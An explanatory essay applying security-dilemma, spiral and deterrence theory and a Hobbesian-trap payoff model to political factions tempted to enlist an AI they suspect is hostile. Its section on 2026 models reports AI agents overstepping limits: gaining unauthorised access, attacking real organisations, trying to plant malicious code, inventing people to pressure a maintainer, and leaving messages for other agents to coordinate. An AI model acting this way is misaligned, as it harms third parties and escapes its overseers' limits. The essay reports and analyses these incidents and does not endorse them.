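# How mutual suspicion drives rival factions to enlist an untrusted AI first

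## Rival factions, an AI neither side trusts, and the security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to make itself safer make the other side less safe. Scholars of international relations developed the idea for states and their armies, but the dilemma can arise between any two rivals, and each can seek protection from an AI's help as well as from conventional weapons.

Suppose that two political parties, the Reds and the Blues, expect a close and bitter election. Both have access to a capable AI system that can plan a campaign, search a rival's computers for weak points and draft a programme of government overnight. Advisers in both parties suspect that the system has aims of its own, and that a party which relies on it will eventually end up serving those aims. In a calmer year, neither party would use it. Then the Reds hear a rumour that the Blues have been using the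 system for a month. Nobody can confirm it. The Reds may face a rival with far better help if they hold back and the rumour is true, but if they turn to the system and the rumour is false, they will have let in something they fear and given the Blues a good reason to do the same.

A faction is any organised side in a rivalry that can decide as one, such as a state, a company, or one part of a government at odds with another. An untrusted AI is a capable AI whose would-be users suspect that its aims are opposed to theirs. It counts as untrusted even if it would in fact have served them loyally. A faction enlists the AI when it accepts the AI's help against a rival, and abstains when it does without that help. Using the AI to correct spelling does not count as enlisting it.

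### Where the idea comes from

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), at about the same time as the historian Herbert Butterfield was working out a very similar idea. Herz started from groups that live side by side with no higher organisation. Each must worry that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to protect itself. That makes the others less secure and pushes them to prepare for the worst, which frightens the first group in turn. Herz applied the dilemma to "men, or groups, or their leaders", so it covered more than states from the start. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024), a survey of mathematical models of conflict, also covers political parties and ethnic or religious groups as well as countries.

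Butterfield cared more about how fairly decent people end up in such a fight. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, Butterfield (1950) observed that each side sees only the enemy's sins while the conflict lasts. Historians writing much later often find that both sides were half right and were caught in a "terrible predicament" that neither had chosen. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, trace this predicament to what Butterfield called counter-fear. A side that knows its own intentions are peaceful has great trouble feeling how its actions frighten the other. The Reds know that they would turn to the AI only because the rumour scared them, so they will find it hard to imagine Blue advisers seeing the same act as a grab for power. According to *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026), his account implies that rivals who could read each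 other's intentions might settle without war, but he never thought such understanding possible.

Most students now learn the idea in the form the political scientist Robert Jervis gave it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He wrote that many of the things a state does to become more secure make other states less secure. This is much less of a problem inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. Britain, by contrast, needed a navy to keep the shipping lanes open, and a navy strong enough for that could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, whatever the British government intended.

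Jervis starts from the fact that states, unlike householders, have no police to protect them. Where no institution can make and enforce rules, cooperation that would reward both sides may bring disaster on whichever side tries it alone. The Reds and the Blues are factions inside one country, with courts and election officials above them, but those authorities can protect them only against what they can detect. If the Blues can take an AI's help without leaving a trace, the Reds have no authority to turn to, and on this one matter the two parties are in roughly the same position as two states.

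Hidden intentions make the security dilemma worse. Booth and Wheeler use a term from philosophy, the "other minds problem", for the inability of leaders ever to know fully what other leaders are thinking. Governments add to the problem by keeping secrets and sometimes by lying. Jervis (2001) points out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that even a state that is certain of its neighbour's goodwill today has to allow for a change later, and that it cannot credibly guarantee its own future conduct either.

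Weapons are a limited guide to their owner's intentions, because even defensive ones can support an attack. According to Booth and Wheeler, Russian and Chinese planners have seen American plans for missile defence this way, since a system that stops incoming missiles could also protect a country that had struck first. The same is true of software. An AI that the Blues took on to guard their own computers would need to know how intruders break in, and the Reds could not tell from outside whether the Blues meant to use that knowledge for defence or attack.

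Fear also narrows the choices people consider. Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covers what happens if only Britain builds, if only Russia builds, and if both build, and it favours building. It never mentions the case in which neither builds. A late-night meeting at Red headquarters could have the same gap. After hearing the rumour, people there might ask only what happens if the other party has the AI and they don't, without discussing the outcome in which both parties leave it alone.

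All this assumes real doubt about the rival's intentions. Once a government has decided that the other side is a definite threat, Booth and Wheeler call its situation a "strategic challenge" rather than a security dilemma. The Blues may want domination, in which case reassuring them would be a mistake. The spiral model, in which fearful rivals provoke each other, and the deterrence model, in which weakness encourages an ambitious rival, give opposite advice on whether to reassure a rival.

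### What changes when the weapon is an AI

Herz, Butterfield and Jervis had fleets and bombs in mind. Applying their ideas to an AI relies mostly on inference, with some scattered evidence.

Help from an AI is harder to detect than a battle fleet, which takes years to build and can be counted through a telescope, because it can amount to a few conversations and a file. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from Anthropic, shows how hard such activity is to notice, even from close up. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found four occasions when its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It disclosed three of them in July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January, but the company found it only in August, in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed. Anthropic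 owned the model and held the complete records, whereas the Reds have only a rumour. The same difficulty hurts an innocent faction, which has very little evidence to show that it has abstained.

Unlike a battleship, an AI might have a stake in which faction wins. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that an AI must be conscious for this to matter, since developers train these systems to behave in increasingly complex strategic ways, whether or not the strategy is conscious. The paper also warns that a system with badly aligned values could pursue goals that no human wants. Such a system could also have reasons to court both factions and play on their fears.

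So a faction that enlists the AI has a second partner whose promises nobody enforces. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models this relation with a misaligned, acquisitive AI that chooses whether to trade with humans or steal from them when no third party is strong enough to punish theft. In the model, when several such AIs compete for what humans produce, people can leave a predatory one for another, and the threat of their leaving limits theft. This should reassure a faction that has several strong systems to choose from, but it is much less reassuring for the Reds if only one system is good enough to match what the Blues are supposed to have and the election is in six weeks.

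The last difference seems the most important. A bursting cannon kills its own crew, but an AI that the Blues had let into their campaign, and later into government, could turn on the whole country, including the Reds. This gives the factions a strong common interest, since both would be better off if neither enlisted the AI. Jervis introduces the security dilemma with a similar case, Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit the others get nothing, so each stays only while he expects the rest to stay. But because the danger is shared, once the Blues have brought the AI in, the Reds bear much of the risk of its betrayal whatever they do, so abstaining protects them less.

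### Enlisting and racing to build

The more familiar worry about AI and rivalry is that states or companies will race to build a more powerful system before their competitors do. The same fear arose when American officials and scientists argued over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates replied, in words Jervis quotes, that "if we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Someone at Red headquarters could say much the same about letting the rival faction enlist the AI first.

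An arms race, such as one to build a bomb, is slow and expensive, and a faction without laboratories, chips and engineers cannot enter it. The Reds would only have to decide to enlist the AI, because it already exists. A small party or a single ministry can do that as easily as a great power can, perhaps in an afternoon, which leaves very little time to check a rumour or talk to the other side.

Racing to build an AI and enlisting an untrusted one also differ in what people believe about the machine. A team building its own system may sincerely expect that it will be safe, or that there will be time to fix it. The expert evidence doesn't rule this out. A 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, concluded that extreme confidence is hard to justify either way about whether power-seeking AI threatens human survival. A faction that enlists an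 untrusted AI, by contrast, already distrusts the system and goes ahead because it fears its rival more. Builders also at least begin with control over what they are making, while the enlister deals with a system that other people made and whose workings it may be unable to inspect.

Racing to build an AI can turn into enlisting an untrusted one. This happens when a company rushes to build a model, comes to doubt it, and still puts it to work because a competitor is close behind. This may well be the most likely way the problem arises in practice, since developers are usually the first people to have both a powerful system and reasons to suspect it.

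### Models in use in 2026

People use capable AI before they fully trust it. The British government's AI Security Institute notes that people increasingly give models long tasks to carry out without human supervision, in a report on a case where this went badly (AISI, 2026).

In July 2026 the institute ran a routine security exercise in which AI agents, models that carry out many steps on their own, had to break into a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 actions directed at real people and organisations on the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused,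 and the institute found no resulting harm.

The conditions were unusual. The institute had deliberately opened internet access and switched off filters that the public versions carry, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later simulated the episode in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

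Researchers disagree about how alarming this is. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and she worries more about people who deliberately equip such agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety group Apollo Research, pointed out that developers have enormous financial reasons to stop this behaviour but still have not managed to. On either view, the agents were pursuing the task their users had set but ignored limits on how to do it. That is a milder fault than having aims opposed to the user's, so the incident is evidence about unreliable helpers more than about hostile ones.

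An agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and AISI found that later agents picked these up and used them. Those agents had the same task, so they had no conflict to overcome. Still, if the Reds and the Blues each enlisted a copy of the same model, neither could assume that the two copies would stay on opposite sides.

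The institute responded by planning tighter network controls, live monitoring and better-designed tests. It did not propose to stop working with such models. That is unsurprising for a body whose job is to test them, but most users with a job to finish probably reason in a similar way.

The research literature does not appear to contain a documented case of a faction knowingly enlisting a hostile AI against a rival. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) comes nearest. It criticises "AI collaborationists" and argues that the people whom AI threatens would resist it better if they supported one another. Its everyday example is the specialist who earns large sums by working to replace other people's livelihoods. Enlisting an AI that one believes to be hostile would go much further. The lack of a recorded case is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because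 a faction that had done it would want to hide it from its own supporters as well as from its rival.

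## The spiral model and the deterrence model

Suppose the Reds decide that the Blues have probably enlisted the AI, as rumoured. They still have to choose a response. They could threaten to expose and prosecute the Blues, or enlist the AI themselves. They could also try to calm things down by promising not to enlist the AI and giving the Blues something they want. Which of these would help depends mostly on why the Blues turned to the AI, which the Reds don't know.

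Governments face the same choice with foreign rivals, which Jervis discusses in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). The chapter compares two accounts of how a policy meant to keep the peace can end in war. Scholars now call them the spiral model and the deterrence model.

### How each policy can backfire

In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes its rival, expecting this to make the rival behave better. The rival takes this as a sign of hostile aims, so it arms, demands more, or becomes more willing to fight for what it has. The first government decides that it was too lenient and punishes harder. Two sides with only minor differences can end up at war this way, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout on Jervis's chapter. If conflicts grow this way, conciliation is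 the safer policy.

In the deterrence model, the trouble starts when a government makes a concession in the hope of satisfying its rival. The rival thinks that its threats forced the concession and that more threats will bring more, so it makes new demands. Eventually the government loses patience and says that it will fight, but by then the rival has learned to ignore such warnings and goes too far. The handout identifies two misperceptions here and only one in the spiral model. The appeaser is wrong about the effect of conceding, and the rival is then wrong about the appeaser's final warning. A government in this position should have been firm from the beginning.

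In the spiral model, the rival mainly wants to be safe. In the deterrence model, it wants to expand. The deterrence model also assumes that the rival fully understands that the government facing it is peaceful, as the political scientist Charles Glaser draws out in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992). That assumption explains why arming is supposed to be harmless. A rival that knows you will never attack has no reason to fear your weapons unless it attacks you.

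Richard Perle, then an aide to the American senator Henry Jackson, once said Jackson reasoned that if the Soviets were aggressive, the United States would need more arms, and if they weren't, it would only have wasted some money. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) gives this as an example of leaders assuming that others can see their peaceful intentions. If the Soviets could not see them, their reaction to the extra arms might do much more harm than the wasted money. The reasoning is even weaker for a faction that enlists an untrusted AI "just in case", because the AI might betray it even if its rival never reacts.

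Jervis described the quarrel between supporters of the two models as more a disagreement about what particular states want than a clash of theories. He did not think that one model was right and the other wrong. Two people could accept both models and still disagree about what the Blues want. The handout points out that threats and concessions would sometimes both work, or both fail. The diagnosis matters most when one policy would help and the other would make things worse.

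### Germany, Hitler and Fashoda

The standard example of a spiral is the naval race between Germany and Britain before the First World War. Germany built up its navy to dissuade Britain from acting against German interests, but Britain responded by building more ships and moving closer to France (Good Authority, *Good to Know*, 2024). Germany's costly buildup therefore left it facing a stronger and less friendly Britain.

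British officials disagreed at the time about what kind of rival Germany was. In January 1907 Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office wrote a memorandum, quoted by Classics of Strategy, that compared Germany's behaviour to that of a "professional blackmailer" and called for "unbending determination". His colleague Thomas Sanderson wrote a rebuttal. According to Jervis (1989), in *Le débat sur les notions de dissuasion et de sécurité*, many British liberals believed that Germany's motives were mostly defensive and that harsh diplomacy would only increase its fears. Jervis thought that nobody could be sure, even in 1989, whether the view of Germany that guided British policy had been correct.

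Later research has not settled the matter. Jervis credits the historian Fritz Fischer with showing that Germany's internal politics made conciliation difficult and perhaps unlikely to succeed. But Glaser notes that even proof that Germany deliberately started the war would not refute the spiral model, because the Germans might have wanted war out of insecurity. This is a fair defence, but it makes the model rather hard to test, since a historian who looks long enough can find some fear behind almost any act of aggression.

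Hitler is the usual example for the deterrence model. At Munich in 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia, hoping this would satisfy Hitler. Instead it convinced Hitler that Britain would not fight for its friends. Jervis accepts that conciliation was a mistake, but he doubts that firmness would have kept the peace, because Hitler preferred fighting to making the concessions that peace required. If Britain and France had understood this, they would have fought him earlier and on better terms. The case is therefore good evidence that concessions can encourage an aggressor, but much weaker evidence that threats can stop one.

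Fashoda is a better example of firmness working. In 1898 a British force confronted a small French expedition at this post on the upper Nile, in an area both countries claimed. Britain refused to bargain and prepared its fleet, and France withdrew. Within six years the two countries concluded the Entente Cordiale, the agreement that began their partnership. If threats always bred hostility, we would expect years of French resentment and rearmament instead. *From Berlin to Moscow* attributes the agreement mainly to the parallel decline of both countries, which had left them in similar defensive positions. If so, British firmness may have done little to produce the friendship, though it did not prevent it.

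A quarrel can also escalate step by step without either side misjudging the other. Relations between the United States and Japan worsened steadily through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominating China, and the United States would rather fight than let Japan succeed. Jervis concludes that the exchange of threats, though it looks like a spiral, mostly revealed a conflict that was already there. If the Reds and the Blues lean on an AI more heavily every month, the trend alone won't show that they have misunderstood each other.

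### Three kinds of spiral

Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral, and the political scientist Stephen Van Evera thinks this held back later research. His *Three Types of Spirals* separates three kinds with different causes and remedies. His examples all concern states, but each kind has a plausible counterpart among factions that could enlist an AI.

In a knowing spiral, a state knows that its precautions will threaten its neighbour and that the neighbour will probably respond, but it goes ahead because it sees no other way to be safe. Nobody has misperceived anything, and Van Evera calls the result a tragedy. In the enlistment version, the Red leaders understand that the Blues are frightened and that enlisting the AI will frighten them more. They expect the Blues to find out and rely on the AI more heavily, but they enlist it anyway because they think that abstaining alone would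 lose them the election and perhaps their freedom afterwards. An honest talk with the Blues would not stop this spiral, since each party already knows what the other would say. Something about the situation would have to change, such as the chance of detecting enlistment or the damage that a party suffers by abstaining alone.

In the **spiral of false belief in threats**, a state threatens its rival on purpose because it believes frightened states usually give in. When the rival resists, the state decides it was too gentle. Van Evera's examples include Kaiser Wilhelm II and the American general Curtis LeMay. Political scientists call giving in to the stronger side "bandwagoning" and resisting it "balancing". Van Evera's remedy is for leaders to learn that states balance more often than they bandwagon. A Red strategist who believes the opposite might leak the news that the party has begun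 working with the AI, expecting the Blues to lose heart and offer a deal. If the Blues enlist the AI the same week instead, the strategist would recommend giving it more access and leaking that too.

A state can also threaten or injure its rival without realizing it. In 1950 American troops advanced through North Korea towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. Jervis reports that the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders took it as proof of unremitting hostility. Van Evera adds that states often teach themselves a flattering history that barely mentions their own past aggression, so they can't see why anyone would hold a grudge.

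Suppose that the Reds ask the AI to check the electoral roll for errors. They regard this as tidying up, not as enlisting the AI against anyone. But four years ago a Red official wrongly struck thousands of Blue voters off the roll. The Reds have mostly forgotten this, while the Blues talk about it constantly. When the Blues respond by enlisting the AI, the Reds see an unprovoked attack on the election. Van Evera's remedy is for each side to study the other's interests and be honest about its own record. This would help here, and would be much easier than anything that could stop a knowing spiral.

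Van Evera prefers to reserve the name "spiral model" for conflicts fed by misperception, and to call the knowing kind a security dilemma. With an AI, secrecy probably affects how common each kind is. A faction can't intimidate its rival with help that the rival doesn't know about, so spirals driven by a false belief in threats happen only if someone boasts or leaks. The other two kinds need only an accidental discovery. A faction seems especially likely to overlook the threat it poses to its rival, because much of what an AI does for it looks like ordinary office work to the people who asked for it.

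### Rivals who are both greedy and afraid

Jervis's two models do not cover every kind of rival. Glaser separates two questions that the models combine, which are whether a state is greedy, meaning it wants to expand for reasons other than safety, and whether it is insecure. The spiral model describes a state that is insecure but not greedy, and the deterrence model describes one that is greedy but secure. A state can also be both, and Glaser considers this the most important type that the models omit. He treats greed and insecurity as matters of degree but simplifies each to a yes or no for the analysis.

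He also avoids the usual labels, "status quo" and "expansionist". A state that is happy with its borders may still attack a neighbour out of fear, so a government may need to deter a state that isn't greedy. Similarly, the Blues could be content with a fair election and still use the AI to break into Red computers, if they had convinced themselves that the Reds were about to do the same to them.

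Rivals that are both greedy and insecure are the hardest to handle. If a government threatens such a rival, the rival becomes more afraid and may become harder to deter. If the government holds back, the rival sees a chance to take what it always wanted. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, suggests that Russia may be such a state, one that had designs on Ukraine before there was any prospect of Ukraine joining NATO and that also feared NATO's expansion. If so, the West probably never had a good way to prevent the invasion. NATO held out the possibility of membership to Ukraine without granting it, which may have alarmed Russia without deterring it.

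Glaser's 1992 article also warns readers about a name. People often mistake the "deterrence model" for deterrence theory in general. Deterrence theory is about how threats of resistance or punishment can stop an attack, and it says little about what sort of rival will receive them. The deterrence model takes a definite position on five further matters:

- The rival is highly expansionist.
- The two sides have few interests in common.
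- The rival understands that the defender is peaceful.
- The rival will read concessions as weakness.
- Backing down on one issue damages the defender's credibility on others.

Someone can reject all five and still believe in deterrence. The Reds might want a law that punishes any party caught using the AI even if they think the Blues are decent people who panicked. Likewise, a case in which threats provoked a frightened rival is evidence against applying the deterrence model to that rival, but it doesn't show that deterrence never works.

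### Telling fear from ambition

Suppose the Blues enlisted the AI because they thought the Reds were about to. They are then a conditional faction, one that abstains if it expects its rival to abstain and enlists if it expects its rival to enlist. If they instead wanted to win so badly that they would have enlisted the AI even if they were sure the Reds were abstaining, they are a committed enlister. The Reds might be unable to tell the two cases apart, because in both they could see the same unusually good speeches and strange traffic on the Blues' network. The table applies Jervis's models to this situation. Its entries are inferences from the models, because nobody appears to have tested the models on factions dealing with an untrusted AI.

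| Why the Blues enlisted | If the Reds are firm | If the Reds are conciliatory |
|---|---|---|
| **Fear** (spiral model) | The Blues feel that they were right to be afraid. They rely on the AI more and hide it better. | The Blues have less to fear and can stop, provided that they believe the Reds. |
| **Ambition** (deterrence model) | The Blues may stop or cut back, if they expect the penalty to cost more than the AI's help is worth. | The Blues see weakness. They keep the AI and ask for more. |

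A faction can be firm without enlisting the AI in return. This is easy to miss because the usual firm response to a battleship in an arms race is to build another one. The Reds, for example, could threaten prosecution or refuse to work with the Blues in parliament.

Conciliation can also fail with a rival that really is afraid. In his study of the Cold War, Jervis calls a security dilemma "deep" when both sides would give up expansion in exchange for safety, but no available arrangement would make both feel safe. He cites Henry Kissinger's argument that revolutionary governments are disruptive because nobody can reassure them. If each party can feel secure only when it has better help than the other, a sincere wish for peace on both sides won't be enough.

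The MIT handout adds some conditions that could affect whether firmness or appeasement is safer. Firmness is safest when the rival is an aggressor and knows it, because such a rival is probing to see whether anyone has noticed. Some aggressors sincerely forget each act of aggression once they have committed it, and appeasing them may be less dangerous than confronting them. A concession also does less harm when the rival's claim is legitimate, because it sets a narrower precedent. Conceding something that the rival can use to take more is riskier. By that standard, letting the Blues keep the AI in return for a promise of good behaviour would be a poor bargain, because the AI might help them break the promise later.

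Jervis listed what the archives should contain if the Cold War was a security dilemma. Leaders on both sides would have been preoccupied with defence. They would have regretted the conflict and looked for ways to reduce it, while suspecting that the other side's friendly gestures were tricks. They would have expanded only when they thought their own security depended on it. A historian trying to work out which row the Reds are in could look for similar evidence in the minutes of the Blues' meetings. It would suggest a security dilemma if the Blues first used the AI after hearing a story about the Reds, or if somebody proposed stopping once the Reds could show that they had abstained. It would suggest the opposite if the Blues had also used the AI against a small third party that threatened nobody.

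Without the minutes, the Reds have only the Blues' behaviour to go on. Jervis thinks behaviour is rarely enough to reveal motives, because people do the same hostile things whether they hope for gain or fear loss. If it were enough, he adds, states would presumably recognise a security dilemma when they were in one.

Getting hold of private records might not solve the problem either. The historian Robert Seton-Watson argued that Disraeli's government greatly exaggerated Russia's ambitions in the Eastern crisis of the 1870s. He thought the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London would have reassured even the cabinet's most confirmed enemy of Russia. Jervis replies that if the British had been able to read the telegrams, the Russians could have used them to deceive. The Blues could likewise write reassuring minutes for the Reds to find, and an AI that can draft a government programme overnight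 could presumably draft a year of such minutes.

A worse difficulty is that the question may have no single answer. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to protect the Soviet Union and Cuba from the United States, but recent scholarship suggests that he also wanted to use them to pressure West Berlin, which sounds like ambition. Yet Jervis thinks Khrushchev cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which sounds like fear again. Similarly, the Blues might want the AI in order to win power, and want power because they expect a Red government to put them on trial. Whether they count as ambitious or afraid depends on how far back one follows their reasons.

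Evidence can still help. Good Authority advises policymakers to consider several explanations of a rival's behaviour and to decide in advance what would count against the one they favour. Jervis, quoted in the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a study guide, likewise urges people debating policy to ask what behaviour by the adversary would count as evidence. Before the next rumour arrives, the Reds could write down what they would expect to see if the Blues were merely frightened. They might also learn from how the Blues respond to a limited threat or to a sacrifice made to show restraint, though both are risky if the Reds have misjudged the Blues.

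Since some doubt will remain, Jervis recommends policies that will not fail disastrously if the diagnosis is wrong. Such a policy shows a willingness to fight, to deter an aggressive rival, along with a willingness to respect the rival's interests, to reassure a frightened one. He admitted in 1988 that neither decision-makers nor academics had fully worked out how to do this. The Reds have at least one fairly safe option, which is to have human specialists secure their computers. This could make attacks less rewarding for an ambitious Blue party and would give a frightened one very little new to fear.

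## How fear of a few committed enlisters spreads to the rest

The Reds may enlist the AI even if both they and the Blues would rather abstain as long as the other did. A few factions would enlist it whatever their rivals did, and the Reds can't tell whether the Blues are one of them. Thomas Hobbes described the same problem among people in general in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that because some people enjoy conquest, others who would gladly live within modest bounds have to build up their power too, or they won't last long.

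Hobbes did not work out how many such people it takes. The economists Baliga and Sjöström did this for countries deciding whether to buy new weapons. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) gives conditions under which even a tiny chance of meeting a truly aggressive rival makes every country arm. *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011) gives a simpler version in which each side picks a "hawkish" or a "dovish" action.

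Reading "hawkish" as "enlist the AI" is a new use of their game, and nobody appears to have tested it on real factions. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) makes the closest published claim, that conflicts between lesser powers make it more likely that someone deploys a poorly controllable AI or gives it risky powers. It calls this its most speculative hypothesis because there is little direct evidence for it.

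### The payoffs

The Reds and the Blues each decide once, at the same time, without seeing what the other does. The table gives the Reds' results, and the Blues' results mirror them.

| | Blues abstain | Blues enlist |
|---|---|---|
| **Reds abstain** | 0 | −d |
| **Reds enlist** | g − c | −c |

Here g is the gain from being the only side with the AI's help, and d is the loss from being the only side without it. Everything a faction gives up or risks by enlisting, including betrayal by the AI, is counted in c. If both factions enlist, neither gets ahead and each still bears its own c. Baliga and Sjöström assume that d is larger than g, on the grounds that conflict destroys value.

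Each party knows its own c but not its rival's. This is fairly realistic, since c depends on private matters such as how strongly the leaders believe their advisers' warnings and how much they have left to lose. Everything else in the table is common knowledge.

Suppose, for illustration, that g is 1, d is 8, and c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, C, of 10. One faction in ten is then a committed enlister, with c below 1. It would enlist even if its rival were certain to abstain, because the gain from enlisting alone exceeds c. Two in ten are committed abstainers, with c above 8. They would rather suffer the full loss from a rival's enlistment than let the AI in. The other seven are conditional factions, which want to do whatever their rival does.

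Committed enlisters could include a party facing certain defeat and prosecution, or one whose leaders think all talk of AI betrayal is science fiction. Lukas Gloor, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, pictures a rogue AI offering its services to governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain".

### How the cutoff climbs

Suppose at first that only committed enlisters enlist. The Reds then face a 10% chance that the Blues have the AI. If the Reds abstain, they have a 10% chance of losing 8, for an average loss of 0.8. If they enlist, they have a 90% chance of gaining 1, for an average gain of 0.9, but they lose c for certain. Enlisting is therefore better for any Red party whose c is below 1.7, even one whose c is 1.5 and who has no wish to exploit a rival that abstains.

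The Blues can work this out too. They now have to reckon with a 17% chance that the Reds will enlist, which makes enlisting worthwhile for any Blue party with a cost below 2.19. The Reds can foresee that as well, which raises the cutoff to 2.53. In general, a party that sees a chance p of its rival enlisting will enlist if its own cost is below g + p(d − g), or 1 + 7p in this example. Each step of the climb is smaller than the last, and the cutoff settles at

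gC / (C − d + g) = 10 / 3 ≈ 3.33.

The leaders do all of this reasoning before anyone acts. A Red party with a cost of 2.4, for example, would abstain if it feared only committed enlisters, and would still abstain if it also counted the Blues who fear committed enlisters. It enlists because it takes the reasoning one step further. Real campaign committees may not think this far ahead, but three steps beyond the committed enlisters account for about two-thirds of the climb.

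The committed abstainers stop this spiral. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) describes a second, more benign spiral that starts with them. At worst, every faction except the committed abstainers enlists, which puts the cutoff, the cost below which a faction enlists, at 8. But a faction facing an 80% chance of an enlisting rival will enlist only if its cost is below 6.6. If its rival reasons the same way, the cutoff drops to 5.62 and then to 4.93. The two spirals meet at 3.33, so this is the only cutoff at which both sides' expectations are correct.

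At that cutoff, each party enlists 33% of the time. Both abstain in 44% of cases, compared with 81% if only committed enlisters enlisted. Both enlist in 11%, and in the remaining 44% only one does, leaving the other without help.

Of all factions, 10% are committed enlisters and another 23% are conditional factions that enlist out of fear, for a total of 33%. If the Reds learn only that the Blues have enlisted the AI, there is about a 70% chance that the Blues acted out of fear rather than ambition. That favours reassurance, though it would be the wrong policy in the other 30% of cases.

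Jervis thought spirals arise partly because the people caught in them do not understand them. The factions here end up worse off even though they understand their situation perfectly, as in Van Evera's knowing spiral.

Fear spreads this way only if each side is unsure of the other's cost. Suppose everyone knows the Blues' cost is 5. The Reds then know that the Blues are neither committed enlisters nor close to it. The Blues still face a 10% chance that the Reds are committed enlisters, but that chance would lead only a party with a cost below 1.7 to enlist. The parties can therefore settle on an outcome in which the Blues abstain and only committed Reds enlist. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that no contagion can occur if one player's preferences are common knowledge.

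### When there are no committed abstainers

If d rises to 11 and nothing else changes, even the party that most fears the AI, with a cost of 10, would rather enlist it than be the only one without it. That leaves no committed abstainers to stop the cutoff from rising. The cutoff now goes up by exactly 1 at each step, from 1 to 2 to 3 and so on, until it reaches 10 and everyone enlists.

A small number of committed enlisters is reassuring only if there are also some committed abstainers. If g is only 0.1, committed enlisters are 1% of factions, and the cutoff starts at 0.1 and rises to 0.209 and then 0.328. It still reaches 10 on the 27th step. With d at 8, the same 1% would bring total enlistment to only about 5%.

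Even this depends on how costs are distributed among the factions. The 2004 paper calls the exact requirement the multiplier condition. It holds if F(c) × d is at least c for every cost c up to the maximum, C, where F(c) is the share of factions with a cost below c. Evenly spread costs meet this condition whenever d is above C, but it may fail if low costs are rare.

Suppose the share of factions with a cost below c is (c/10)² instead of c/10. With g at 1 and d at 11, committed enlisters are again 1% of factions, but enlistment now stops rising at 1.3%. Few factions have costs just above those of the committed enlisters, so fear of the committed enlisters changes few decisions. This peace is less secure than it looks because, with no committed abstainers, all factions would enlist if they came to expect universal enlistment.

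Baliga and Sjöström contrast their game with a 1997 model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, which has only greedy states and security seekers. If greedy states are rare enough in that model, security seekers have no reason to arm. Which model fits better depends on whether a large middle group of factions is uneasy about the AI but not terrified of it. Such a group probably exists for today's AI systems, since people disagree so much about how dangerous those systems are.

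### Fear of the AI itself

The main component of c is a faction's fear that the AI will turn on it after being enlisted. This fear has no close counterpart in an arms race, and in this game it deters factions from enlisting the AI. If C rises from 10 to 20, so that factions on average see twice as much downside in enlisting, enlistment falls from 33% to 7.7%. The table shows other values of C, with g still 1 and d still 8.

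| Highest possible cost, C | Committed enlisters | All who enlist | Both parties abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5% | 100% | 0% |
| 9 | 11% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 33% | 44% |
| 15 | 6.7% | 12.5% | 77% |
| 20 | 5% | 7.7% | 85% |

The share of committed enlisters barely changes across the first three rows, while total enlistment rises from a third of factions to all of them. A modest loss of fear turns a few more factions into committed enlisters, but it also removes the committed abstainers who were keeping the others from enlisting. Committed abstainers fall from 60% of factions at C = 20 to 20% at C = 10 and zero at C = 8.

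The factions act on how dangerous they believe the AI to be, whether or not they are right. A mistaken belief that the AI is safe therefore does harm in two ways, because it leads each faction to underrate the danger of enlisting the AI and gives each more reason to expect its rival to enlist it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that apparent success in aligning AI, or getting it to pursue the goals people intend, could make governments complacent. A year without an incident might make the Reds and the Blues complacent too.

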